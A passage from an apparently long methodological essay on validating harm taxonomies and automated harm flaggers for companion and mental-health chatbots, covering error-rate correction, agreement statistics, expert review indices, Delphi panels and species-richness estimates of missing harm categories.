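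These error rates also pool all 28 codes, so they are unsuitable for correcting the rate of a single code. The model flagged claims of a unique connection in 7.7% of chatbot messages for the average participant. Correcting that figure with the pooled error rates gives −6%, so that code must have a lower false-positive rate than the average, but 20 messages are too few to measure it. The same problem appears in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because specificity was estimated from three labels.

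Error rates from an enriched sample distort the corrected rate even more. Over all 560 messages, sensitivity is 0.96 and the false-positive rate is 0.31. Applying those figures to the random half gives a corrected rate of −22%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by estimating error rates on a subsample from the same weighted draw as the content they measure.

The correction fails in two more situations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it is unstable when sensitivity is barely higher than the false-positive rate. If the two are 0.30 and 0.20, a change of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points. Reweighting also can't show how many defects there are when the flagger flags nothing, as happened with the automated judge on one dataset in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions. That study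 offers its corrected rates only as rough orders of magnitude, because it measured recall per type of defect but needed it per turn.

A corrected rate needs a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the sample of messages and the sample used to measure the flagger's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval and shows how to narrow it by dividing human labelling between positives and negatives. Errors also cluster, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, resamples whole papers. For chat logs, the equivalent is to resample users. One of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants contributed 31% of all the messages, so a random sample of messages reflects that person more than it reflects most of the others.

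### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the model to sharpen them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version called PPI++:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (model's rate in all texts − model's rate in the labelled sample)

If the model flags a larger share of the labelled sample than of the full data, the sample probably contains a larger share of cases than usual, so the formula lowers the human rate to compensate. The weight λ depends on how closely the model's flags track human labels, and when λ is zero the model has no influence on the estimate.

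With the counts from the random half, the best λ is about 0.36. If the model's average flag rate over the full logs were 16% instead of 17.5%, the estimate would move from 8.9% to 8.4%. Using the model's labels improves precision about as much as 85 extra human labels would. At this level of agreement, even hundreds of thousands of model labels could improve precision less than a few days of human labeling.

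PPI++ needs human labels from a random sample of the texts under study. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse error rates measured on earlier texts, which saves labelling, but this works only if the flagger has the same error rates on the new texts. A flagger tested on users in crisis may have different error rates on students asking for help with homework.

### Deciding which categories to report

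A team can also refuse to report categories that the flagger handles badly. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion to seek outside help. xAI's Grok 4.3 coded the 41,450 replies on many fields.

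One researcher coded 100 of the replies without seeing Grok's answers. The team then analysed only the fields with a kappa above 0.60. Ten fields relevant to their questions passed, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.88. The fields that failed included the type of person or service a chatbot recommended, at 0.54.

Another was whether the chatbot accepted the user's wish to talk only to it, which had a kappa of 0.28. Coders had to distinguish between replies that released the user from an obligation ("you don't have to call anyone") and replies that endorsed the arrangement ("it's just you and me"). Leaving this out was right given the low kappa, but it removed the behaviour closest to the one in the invented exchange.

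Nepal and colleagues used a single human coder, so they could not tell whether the failed fields had vague definitions or Grok had misread good ones. The sample was also enriched, with most of the replies drawn from groups that Grok had coded as showing less common behaviours. Kappas of 0.54 and 0.68 from about 100 such replies are too close together for a cutoff of 0.60 to separate good fields from bad ones with much confidence.

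The rule is still much better than relying on percent accuracy. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze validated their labels for the companion app Replika with accuracy alone, which was 72% for types of user message, 84% for types of reply and 86.8% for whether a reply was harmful. Their model put 90.9% of replies into one type and labeled 15.2% harmful. If their test samples had a similar mix, a program that gave every reply the most common type would score about 91%, compared with the model's 84%, and one that never flagged harm would score about 85%, compared with the model's 86.8%.

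An accuracy of 86.8% with those harm rates implies a kappa of about 0.49. The flagger may well be useful, but without the four counts, readers can't tell how many of the 15.2% were false flags.

### Whether agreement justifies replacing people

To validate a flagger, researchers often compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. If the two are close, a reader may too readily conclude that the flagger can take a person's place. Moore and colleagues call their flagger's agreement with people (0.566) comparable to their agreement with each other (0.613), but they don't argue for replacing people with it.

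The model's kappa compares it with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while the human kappa compares individuals with each other. The published counts allow a fairer comparison, in which two people agreed on 82.5% of the 560 messages and the model agreed with an individual person on between 69% and 79%, depending on how many of its errors were on messages that people disagreed about. So the premise is false here, even though the two kappas are similar.

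Where the premise is true, people and the model may still err in different directions. In the random half, the average person flagged 10.1% of messages, close to the majority's 8.9%, while the model flagged 17.5%. One person's extra flags partly offset another's omissions, but a model that flags too readily does so on every message. Errors can also cancel within a model. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which left its overall rate only four percentage points off. That would be accurate enough for estimating an overall rate, but all 24 errors would matter if each judgment were used to decide whether to interrupt someone's conversation.

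Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three flaggers are each wrong on 10% of messages, independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they share all their errors, the majority vote is still wrong on 10%, but their perfect agreement makes them look accurate.

The suicide study shows some signs that models make the same errors. Grok 4.3 and a model from Mistral agreed on whether a reply contained a referral in 98.6% of cases, whereas Grok and the human coder agreed in 94%. But the human sample was enriched with difficult replies, and the coder may have made mistakes, so the gap is not conclusive evidence of shared error. The models also did not always agree with each other. Nepal and colleagues gave 200 replies to four models, and the share coded as presenting the chatbot as the user's support ranged from 14.5% to 35.0%, though some of that range may come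 from replies for which a model returned unreadable output.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether an LLM can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 texts.

1. Set one person aside. For each text, compare how well that person and the model each match the remaining people.
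2. Count the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's share, because people cost more than models. The model wins if its share is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat for each person, correcting for the number of tests. If the model beats at least half of them, it passes.

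Suppose the person is closer to the others on 12 of 100 texts, the model is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the person's share is 92% and the model's is 88%. With a margin of 0.2, the model wins easily. With a margin of 0.1, it doesn't win, because with only 100 texts and an observed gap of four points, the true gap could plausibly be ten. Since the verdict depends on the margin, the researcher should choose it before seeing the results and base it on how serious an error would be.

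Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed their test with some form of prompt. The test compares models and people on the same basis and takes every person's view into account, so it is clearly better than comparing two kappas.

When harms are rare, the basic version can pass a flagger that never flags anything. Suppose three people all label the same 2 of 100 messages as harmful. The flagger ties with each person on 98 messages and loses on 2, so with a margin of 0.1 it counts as beating all three and passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a harm flagger should use that version or a sample enriched with harmful messages.

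The original test also requires the same people to label all the texts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, so it would suit a design like Moore and colleagues', with seven labellers and three labels per message. The method repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. On real datasets, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task, so passing for one harm category is weak evidence of passing for another.

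Both tests use the people's shared judgement as the standard, so a model can pass while making the same mistakes they do, and may fail if it avoids those mistakes.

### California's "evidence-based methods"

The quality of these checks now has legal consequences. California's SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires operators of companion chatbots to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The provision does not specify a method, minimum accuracy or validation procedure. An operator could cite a clinical questionnaire, a kappa from an enriched sample or a percent accuracy, and the provision does not rank them.

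Hanson notes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that several states have adopted similar wording and that these laws also leave "suicidal ideation" undefined. She knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Language models do well when a user states an intention directly, but they are inconsistent with passive statements. In one test, a chatbot treated "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen" as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

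The reporting rules make weak measurement hard to notice. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to submit to regular independent audits. A later analysis for the Legislature describes a report on the number of crisis referrals issued and the operator's protocols. Annual reports begin on July 1, 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*.

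A count of referrals depends on how many conversations involve a user at risk, how many of those the flagger catches, and how many others it flags by mistake. Suppose two services each have 1,000 at-risk conversations among a million. The first catches 900 and wrongly flags 100 others, while the second catches 300 and wrongly flags 700. If every flag leads to one referral, both services will report 1,000 referrals. To tell them apart, the state would need each flagger's sensitivity and false-positive rate, measured on a random sample that includes conversations the flagger did not flag.

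## Expert review and content validity

Content validity is the degree to which a taxonomy's categories and definitions represent the domain they are supposed to cover. A flagger that always agreed with human coders would still miss every harm its taxonomy left out. Researchers usually assess content validity by asking experts. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012) describe six meanings the term has had in psychological testing in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*. The meanings that matter for a harm taxonomy can be summarized as relevance, clarity and coverage.

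A category is relevant if it belongs in the domain, and clear if readers can tell what it includes. A list has good coverage if its categories together represent the whole domain. Suppose a list of relational harms has only one category, replies that tell the user to stop seeing friends. The category is relevant and clear, but the list has poor coverage. It would miss the invented exchange, in which the chatbot ranks itself above the user's friends but doesn't tell the user to avoid them.

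Face validity means only that a list looks right. A list that starts with suicide, violence and hate looks right to almost anyone, so a reader may never notice that dependence is missing. To judge content validity, reviewers need a written description of the domain to compare the list with.

### Steps in an expert review

1. The authors define the domain: which users and chatbots it includes, which kinds of harm, and whether it covers the user's behaviour or only the chatbot's. They then divide it into parts, such as harm to relationships and harm to beliefs.
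2. They draft categories for each part and decide how narrow the categories should be.
3. They choose a panel whose members between them know every part of the domain.
4. Each panel member rates every category alone, comments on the wording and names anything missing.
5. The authors rewrite, drop or add categories.
6. The same panel, or preferably a new one, rates the revised list.

Wilson and colleagues describe expert review of the finished instrument as best practice. Test authors who revise the wording after a first expert rating can easily skip the second, since they already have a publishable number, but that number applies only to the old wording.

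### Turning votes into an index

The most common measure for a single category is the item content validity index:

item index = experts who endorse the item / experts on the panel

Panel members usually rate relevance on a four-point scale, and either of the top two ratings counts as an endorsement.

For a whole list, researchers calculate a scale index. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers were using two versions without saying which, and that the versions can give different values:

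- Average version = mean of all the item indexes
- Universal version = items that every expert endorses / all items

The industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a different measure in 1975, for checking employment tests. His panels rated each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts call an item essential:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

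Lawshe's content validity ratio is 1 if every panelist rates an item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. Items are removed if their ratio falls below a critical value, the lowest ratio that panelists deciding by coin toss would reach no more than 5% of the time.

Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, preferred the item index but acknowledged that it ignores chance agreement. They corrected it with a formula of the same form as kappa:

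adjusted index = (item index − C) / (1 − C)

C is the probability that exactly A of N experts would endorse the item if each tossed a coin:

C = N! / (A! × (N − A)!) × 0.5^N

With five endorsements from six experts, C = 6 / 64 = 0.094, and the adjusted index is (0.833 − 0.094) / (1 − 0.094) = 0.82. The table compares the measures for a panel of six.

| Experts endorsing | Item index | Adjusted index | Lawshe's ratio | Chance of at least this many by coin toss |
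|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 34.4% |

An item with five of six votes passes a threshold of 0.80 on the item index but fails Lawshe's test. Ayre and Scally (2014) calculated the exact critical value for six panellists as 1.00 in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, so all six must agree. The chance correction hardly changes the result because it only subtracts the probability that the vote occurred by chance, whereas Lawshe's test rejects any item for which that probability is above 5%.

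Published critical values also differ. Wilson and colleagues used an approximation that gives 0.672 for six panellists, which five votes just miss. For seven panellists their value is 0.622, so six votes (a ratio of 0.71) would pass. Ayre and Scally require all seven, and they are right, because seven panellists voting by coin toss would produce six or more endorsements 6.25% of the time. Alqahtani (2026) still uses the approximate values, as a correction to Lawshe's, in the R package *contentValidity*. A team with a small panel can avoid the problem by calculating the probability directly.

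### MIRROR-Eval's six experts

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, built MIRROR-Eval, a benchmark of simulated suicidal crises. They used the item index and the average scale index to check its rubric. The rubric has 24 definitions: five levels of risk to the user, three levels of how well the chatbot recognised that risk, and 16 chatbot behaviours, of which nine are harmful and seven protective.

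Six experts agreed or disagreed with each definition. The published averages and the two lowest scores are enough to work out the vote counts.

| Part of the rubric | Definitions | Average scale index | All six agreed | Five agreed | Four agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's level of risk | 5 | 0.90 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot's recognition of risk | 3 | 0.94 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chatbot's behaviour | 16 | 0.95 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

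All three averages meet the team's threshold of 0.90. On the universal version of the scale index, the rubric would score only 0.71, because only 17 of the 24 definitions had unanimous support. The other seven would fail Lawshe's test, although that test doesn't strictly apply here because the experts judged whether each definition was acceptable, not whether the category was essential. The comparison still shows how much a favourable result depends on the choice of index.

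Coin tosses are also a very low standard, because experts tend to agree with sensible definitions. These six agreed in 135 of 144 votes, or 94%. If each expert had a 94% chance of agreeing with any definition, about 16 definitions would have had unanimous support, six or seven would have had five votes, and about one would have had four or fewer. The actual numbers were 17, five and two. The experts presumably read the definitions carefully, but six yes-or-no votes on a definition can hardly show whether it is weak or strong.

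The two definitions with only four votes each were "early signs" of risk and "substituting professional care" (both 66.7%). Liao and colleagues attribute the dispute over early signs to a real ambiguity between ordinary distress and the first warning of a crisis. That is plausible, and the ambiguity affects more than one label, because a coder who reads a hopeless remark as an early sign will expect more from the chatbot's reply than one who reads it as a bad mood.

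The dispute over professional care affects one of the study's main results. Companion apps averaged 2.02 instances of this behaviour per conversation when the simulated user had suicidal thoughts, and 5.77 when the user had a plan. This was the largest rise for any behaviour and nearly half of the apps' total rise in harmful behaviour. Without this category, the apps would still average 13.4 harmful behaviours in conversations about a plan, compared with 3.9 for general chatbots.

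Liao and colleagues say they updated the rubric in response to the experts' feedback, but they report no second rating. The agreement figures therefore apply to the earlier wording. The new definitions may well be better, but the study gives no evidence that the experts who objected would accept them.

### The Delphi method

Experts who rate a list once, alone, cannot learn from each other's reasons. If they meet to discuss it, the most senior person may sway the rest. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that this clears up disagreements caused by misread definitions and reveals real ones. Ratings may also converge partly because experts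 defer to the majority or dissenters drop out.

Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*, used a two-round online expert survey, known as an eDelphi, to decide which signs of distress or harmful intent a chatbot should monitor. They invited 336 experts; 52 took part and 39 completed both rounds. The panel started with 14 areas drawn from research on psychiatric triage and automated detection. Panelists rated each area's relevance from 1 to 5, ranked the areas by severity, and suggested new wording and missing areas.

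To stay on the list, an area needed a rating of 4 or 5 from at least 70% of the panel. The interquartile range of its ratings (the spread of the middle half) also had to be below 2. The spread rule stops an area from passing when a large minority strongly objects. If 28 of 39 experts rated an area 5 and the other 11 rated it 1, the area would meet the 70% requirement but fail the spread rule.

In the first round, the panel replaced diagnoses on the list with symptoms, reasoning that a chatbot should not try to diagnose anyone. For example, "depressive disorders" became "depressive symptoms". The panel also separated suicidal thoughts from suicidal intent and attempts, which call for different responses. They dropped sleep disorders and proposed five new areas, including pathological grief and obsessive-compulsive symptoms.

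None of the five passed the second round. The panel saw several, such as burnout, as relevant but not an immediate threat to safety. This is reasonable for a triage tool, but it shows how much coverage depends on the definition of the domain. A company interested in all psychological harm could not use the final list of 14 areas as evidence that burnout or grief doesn't matter.

The panel excluded manic symptoms because it argued that a chatbot could not detect them reliably from text. This decision is harder to defend. A category can be relevant even if flaggers can't detect it, and leaving it out of the list makes it harder for readers to see what the flaggers miss. It would be better to keep the category and record that no flagger can yet apply it.

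The results are also inconsistent on psychosis. According to the text, the panel excluded psychotic symptoms for the same reason as mania, but they rank third in the table of final areas. The first round had split psychosis into psychotic symptoms and sensory alterations, so perhaps the panel dropped only one of them. A developer using the list to monitor delusions would need to ask the researchers which version is correct.

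The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is much larger, with 272 experts and three rounds, but it ranks risks and does not validate their categories. The 24 categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The experts saw a standard definition of each category and estimated how severe the harm would be over five years, who was most vulnerable and who was responsible for preventing it.

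A high severity rating doesn't show that a category has sensible boundaries. A broad category includes more ways for a catastrophe to happen than a narrow one, so merging two categories could move them up the ranking even if the experts' beliefs didn't change. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings may hide important distinctions and that some categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong under either "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities".

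The experts' comments exposed one gap in the severity scale, which had no place for harm to AI systems. Experts therefore struggled to rate the AI welfare category. The ratings alone would have made this category look like a minor risk, and the researchers left it out of their main charts.

### Who counts as an expert

Liao and colleagues describe their six raters as clinical and domain professionals. Of the five they name, one is a counselling psychologist, one works at a healthcare office of Singapore's health ministry, and three belong to the Singapore Computer Society's chapter on AI ethics and governance. Practitioners from suicide-prevention and mental health services also did a clinical review, separate from the vote. Each rater's vote counted equally, so a clinical definition could score 0.83 with the counselling psychologist as the only dissenter. Publishing the votes by profession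 would show whether that happened.

Bolpagni and colleagues' panel had far more clinical training but was narrow in other ways. In the second round, about 90% of the panelists were clinical psychologists, nearly all worked in Italy, and almost two thirds had five years' experience or less. The study included no computer scientists. Bolpagni and colleagues suspect that clinicians' doubts about automation pushed the results towards referral to a human.

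The panel's scope may have mattered even more than its membership. The experts considered risks that come from the user, such as suicidal intent, but not harms that come from the chatbot. They advised that a chatbot should, at minimum, listen with empathy to an isolated user. The chatbot in the invented exchange could follow that advice and still make things worse, by listening sympathetically while telling the user that other people don't. The final list includes the user's isolation but has no category for the chatbot's reply.

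Steenstra and Bickmore (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, interviewed ten practising psychology professionals and a healthcare malpractice lawyer about a draft taxonomy based on research into the risks of therapy. The experts called it a "good start" but pointed out that trauma and abuse were missing. They also wanted it to account for a patient's social environment and how long symptoms had lasted. These omissions might never have come up if the experts had only ticked boxes to agree or disagree with each category.

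The interviews also raised a problem with the idea of harm, because therapy often makes people feel worse before they feel better. A category for "negative emotions" would therefore flag some sessions that were going well. The experts described some harms as temporary, such as feeling misunderstood, and others as lasting, such as losing trust in oneself. Some harms appear only later, when the patient broods on what the therapist said. Steenstra and Bickmore responded by measuring changes from each user's baseline. They suggest that a shift of more than one point on a ten-point scale, such as one for hopelessness, could signal a risk. They had no data to support that threshold and left validation of the revised taxonomy against expert judgement to future work.

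An earlier project treated people who had experienced harm as the experts. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people in the US with lived experience of mental health problems who said a chatbot had affected them badly. The researchers built a taxonomy from 290 of the accounts that respondents gave in their own words. It has 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts that shape how a behaviour affects someone. The team then held three workshops with seven lived-experience experts to check whether the taxonomy was valid and complete.

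A list built from people's accounts is more likely to include harms that researchers had not thought of. Respondents can also say how a reply affected them, which a clinician reading a transcript can only infer. But the survey accepted only people who had noticed a bad effect and blamed the chatbot for it. A user who still believes that a chatbot is sentient would probably not report a delusion, and someone who has happily replaced friends with a chatbot may see nothing wrong. About 77% of respondents were aged 18 to 35, children could not take part, and 70% of the accounts concerned ChatGPT.

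Clinicians and relatives may notice what these users don't. But clinicians mostly see people who seek help, and they can disagree among themselves, as those in OpenAI's network did. A panel for relational harms therefore needs both clinicians and people who have used chatbots in the way the taxonomy describes. Averaging their votes would hide disagreement between the two groups. If all five clinicians on a panel of ten endorsed a category and all five users rejected it, the item index would be 0.50, the same as if three clinicians and two users had endorsed it. The authors would need to know which had happened before deciding what to change.

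### Does endorsement make a taxonomy valid?

Expert endorsement of every item in a taxonomy is useful evidence of validity but doesn't establish it. Experts can spot a category that doesn't belong or a definition that misuses a clinical term, so a list that has survived their review is less likely to contain such mistakes. Their endorsement of the items doesn't test whether the list leaves out any harms or whether the categories are applied correctly to conversations.

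Item-by-item ratings do not show whether a list is missing a harm. Ten experts could endorse all 14 of Llama Guard's categories and give it a perfect scale index, even though none of the categories fits the invented exchange. Deleting items can even raise the score. If Liao and colleagues had deleted the two disputed definitions, MIRROR-Eval's average across all its definitions would have risen from 0.94 to 0.96, but the rubric would no longer have covered chatbots that discourage people from seeing a doctor. Asking experts an open question about missing harms helps, especially if they answer before seeing the list. But they can only name harms they recall, so the list also needs testing against real conversations.

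Expert endorsement of a definition also doesn't show that people or models can apply it. MIRROR-Eval defines human connection displacement as presenting the chatbot as exclusive or superior to human relationships, or criticising the people who support the user. At least five of the six experts accepted the definition they saw. In one published example, Grok tells a simulated elderly widow that she can come back and talk at any time, even at 3 a.m. GPT-5.4, the model that labelled the conversations, marked this reply as displacement. Grok doesn't rank itself above anyone or criticise her family in the quoted words, so a coder who followed the definition closely might well leave the reply unmarked.

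Grok's previous reply in that conversation shows how hard the disputed category is to apply. The published definition of substituting professional care covers actively discouraging someone from seeking help but excludes merely failing to suggest it. Grok said that it would not tell the widow to see a doctor "right now", and GPT-5.4 marked the reply as substitution. One expert could agree, because Grok mentioned a doctor only to set the idea aside, while another could see only a failure to suggest help, which the definition excludes. Both could have voted for the definition without finding out that they read it differently.

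The experts in this study reviewed definitions, not the labels that GPT-5.4 produced, so their approval does not show how often readings of a definition diverge. Moore and colleagues' labellers, for instance, barely agreed on platonic affinity even though they were applying their own codebook.

A review can directly test whether experts can apply the taxonomy by having panel members label conversations before they vote on the definitions. Each expert would classify the same 20 or 30 texts, including several that the authors found difficult, and explain any choice that the wording did not settle. If the experts disagreed about Grok's replies, for example, they would know what to ask the authors to change.

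## Testing whether a taxonomy is exhaustive

To find harms that an expert panel missed, a team has to compare its categories with material that nobody chose with those categories in mind.

A taxonomy is formally exhaustive if every harmful conversation has a category to go in. Adding an "other" category is enough to achieve this. If Meta added one to Llama Guard's list, coders could put the invented exchange there, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the label what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. A taxonomy is substantively exhaustive only if every relevant kind of harm has a category whose definition describes it.

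A single harm that fits no category refutes a claim of substantive exhaustiveness, but no number of correctly classified harms can prove it, because the next conversation may contain something new. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) revised the taxonomy in *The AI Risk Repository* until it could hold every relevant risk they had collected from earlier frameworks. The first version had 23 subdomains, according to MIT CSAIL's 2024 announcement of the project. The current version has a 24th, for risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other.

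A claim of exhaustiveness also needs a stated domain and date. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu et al., 2025) collects chatbot failures that can harm the company running the chatbot, so it has a category that covers an AT&T service bot that kept asking a customer to repeat a request. A taxonomy of harms to users could omit that category and still be exhaustive. On the need for a date, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid et al., 2024) quotes a UN advisory body that called a list of AI risks "for all time" a fool's errand. The paper limits the first version of its own taxonomy to near-term and documented harms.

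### Open coding and saturation

In open coding, coders read conversations without a list of categories, describe each harm in their own words and then group the descriptions into kinds. They stop at saturation, when further reading turns up no new kinds. Moore and colleagues, for example, claimed saturation based on the logs of 19 people.

Having coders read conversations can reveal harms that nobody predicted, but only if the taxonomy played no part in choosing the conversations. If a flagger selects them, coders will mostly see the harms it was built to detect. It is better to draw conversations at random and ask coders whether anything worries them before showing them any categories. This takes a lot of reading. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a team has to read about 50,000 to find 500 harmful ones.

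A run of harmful conversations with no new kind of harm is weaker evidence that a taxonomy is exhaustive than it seems. If 2.4% of harmful conversations contain a kind of harm that the coders haven't seen, there is still a 30% chance that the next 50 will contain none. That chance drops below 5% only after 124 conversations.

Slattery and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for earlier frameworks. Their software ranked papers by likely relevance, and one of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant papers in a row. They met that condition while a paper they knew to be relevant was still several thousand places down the list. They attributed this to a bug, and noticed it only because they had named four key papers in advance. When they switched to a different ranking model, the missing paper came up almost immediately.

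After several hundred conversations, people doing open coding have a list of harms in mind and may assign a new harm to an existing category. Teams can check for this by planting a few conversations with unusual harms in the sample and seeing whether coders notice them. Having someone new read the last batch also helps.

### Estimating how many kinds are missing

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. Their methods rely on the number of species caught only once or twice.

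Suppose coders read 500 harmful conversations and assign each one to a single kind of harm. They find 40 kinds, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next harmful conversation will show a new kind:

chance of a new kind = kinds seen once / conversations = 12 / 500 = 2.4%

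This works because a conversation removed at random from the 500 can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its kind is absent from the other 499 only if it is one of the 12 kinds seen once.

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound for the total number of kinds:

minimum kinds = kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52

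In this sample, 12 kinds of harm appear once and six appear twice. We would expect twice as many to appear once as twice if each rare kind occurred in about one conversation in 500. At that rate, the number of kinds missed by chance would equal the number seen once, so an estimated 12 are missing. If some rare kinds are rarer than others, more than 12 are missing, so the estimated total of 52 is a minimum.

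The two estimates are consistent, because 12 missing kinds of harm, each found in one in 500 harmful conversations, would together make up 2.4% of those conversations. The taxonomy would lack almost a quarter of the kinds of harm but have a category for nearly 98% of harmful conversations. Reading another 500 harmful conversations would probably reveal seven or eight of the 12 missing kinds.

Both figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the chance of a new kind is about 0.5% to 4.3%, and the interval for the Chao1 estimate is about 43 to 85. Very rare kinds also barely affect the counts. If there were 100 more kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 harmful conversations, they would add an average of only 0.5 to the 12 kinds seen once, even though some of them could be among the most serious.

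One assumption behind the estimates is that the conversations are a random sample. If a single user contributes five conversations with the same unusual harm, that kind of harm looks well established, although only one person has experienced it. A team with several conversations per user should therefore count how many users experienced each kind. The estimates also apply only to the population sampled, so a sample of adults can't show how many kinds of harm to teenagers are missing from the taxonomy.

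The other two assumptions are that coders keep the same boundaries between kinds throughout and that they can recognise a new kind. Small lapses affect the estimate a lot, because the Chao1 formula squares the number of kinds seen once.

| What the coders do | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new kind | Minimum kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 40 | 12 | 6 | 2.4% | 52 |
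| File four one-off kinds under common ones | 36 | 8 | 6 | 1.6% | 41 |
| Split six conversations off from common kinds | 46 | 18 | 6 | 3.6% | 73 |

Coders who overlook new harms make the taxonomy look more complete than it is, so a low estimate of missing harms is reassuring only if the team has also tested whether the coders notice unusual cases.

### The size and contents of "other"

Once a taxonomy is in use, the "other" category gives a quick test. If it contains a large share of the harmful conversations, the taxonomy may be missing a category, but the size of the share means little until someone reads those conversations.

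One of Slattery and colleagues' two taxonomies sorts risks by cause, and 21% of the coded risks were labeled "other" because neither a human nor an AI was clearly responsible. Some sources did not say who caused the risk, which no change to the categories could fix. Other risks came from interactions between people and AI systems, which could be a separate category. The invented exchange would fit there because the user offers a thought about being understood and the chatbot turns it against the user's friends.

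A small "other" category can make a taxonomy look more exhaustive than it is, because coders often choose a category that nearly fits over "other", which feels like giving up. To find these cases, coders can record how well each label fits, on a scale from "exactly" to "barely", and the team can then read the poor fits along with the items in "other".

The share in "other" also depends on what the team has already excluded. Slattery and colleagues left 219 of the 1,725 risks out of their second taxonomy, which sorts risks by domain, because the source gave too little detail or didn't describe a risk as they defined it. That is reasonable for an entry such as "Governance - Regulation", which doesn't explain what could go wrong. But a team could make any taxonomy look exhaustive by ruling whatever doesn't fit out of scope, so it should publish its exclusions.

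### Mapping independent incidents onto the list

A team can also check whether the taxonomy has a suitable category for each incident in a collection made by other people. The incidents should be different from those used to build the taxonomy.

In an early AIAAIC project of this kind, Abercrombie and colleagues used AIAAIC's public collection of more than 1,500 AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and issues to build a taxonomy with nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Between February and April 2024, their working group tested drafts in nine rounds, making over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. The volunteers compared their answers, used Krippendorff's alpha to find disputed definitions, and revised the taxonomy as they went.

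With about 26 annotations per incident, Abercrombie and colleagues could see clearly where a definition confused people, but 39 incidents are too few to rule out gaps in the taxonomy. Even if all 39 had been a random sample and had fitted perfectly, as many as 7% of incidents could still have involved a harm with no category. Alpha can't reveal such a gap, because volunteers may all agree on the same poorly fitting category. The researchers didn't claim the taxonomy was complete; they expected to add new types of harm and acknowledged that nobody outside the working group had tested it.

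Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, ran a larger test of the AIAAIC taxonomy. They combined it with another general taxonomy and a set of privacy risks, then applied the combined taxonomy to 499 incidents involving generative AI. They found one harm that the earlier lists lacked and called it "overburdening ecosystems". In one example, magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that editors closed their online submission forms. The revised taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories.

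Finding only one new harm in 499 incidents is encouraging, but the test was easier to pass than it looks. Some of the incidents came from AIAAIC's collection, which had already shaped the taxonomy. Li and colleagues also recorded at most the two most severe harms in each incident, so a less severe harm that fit no category could have gone unrecorded.

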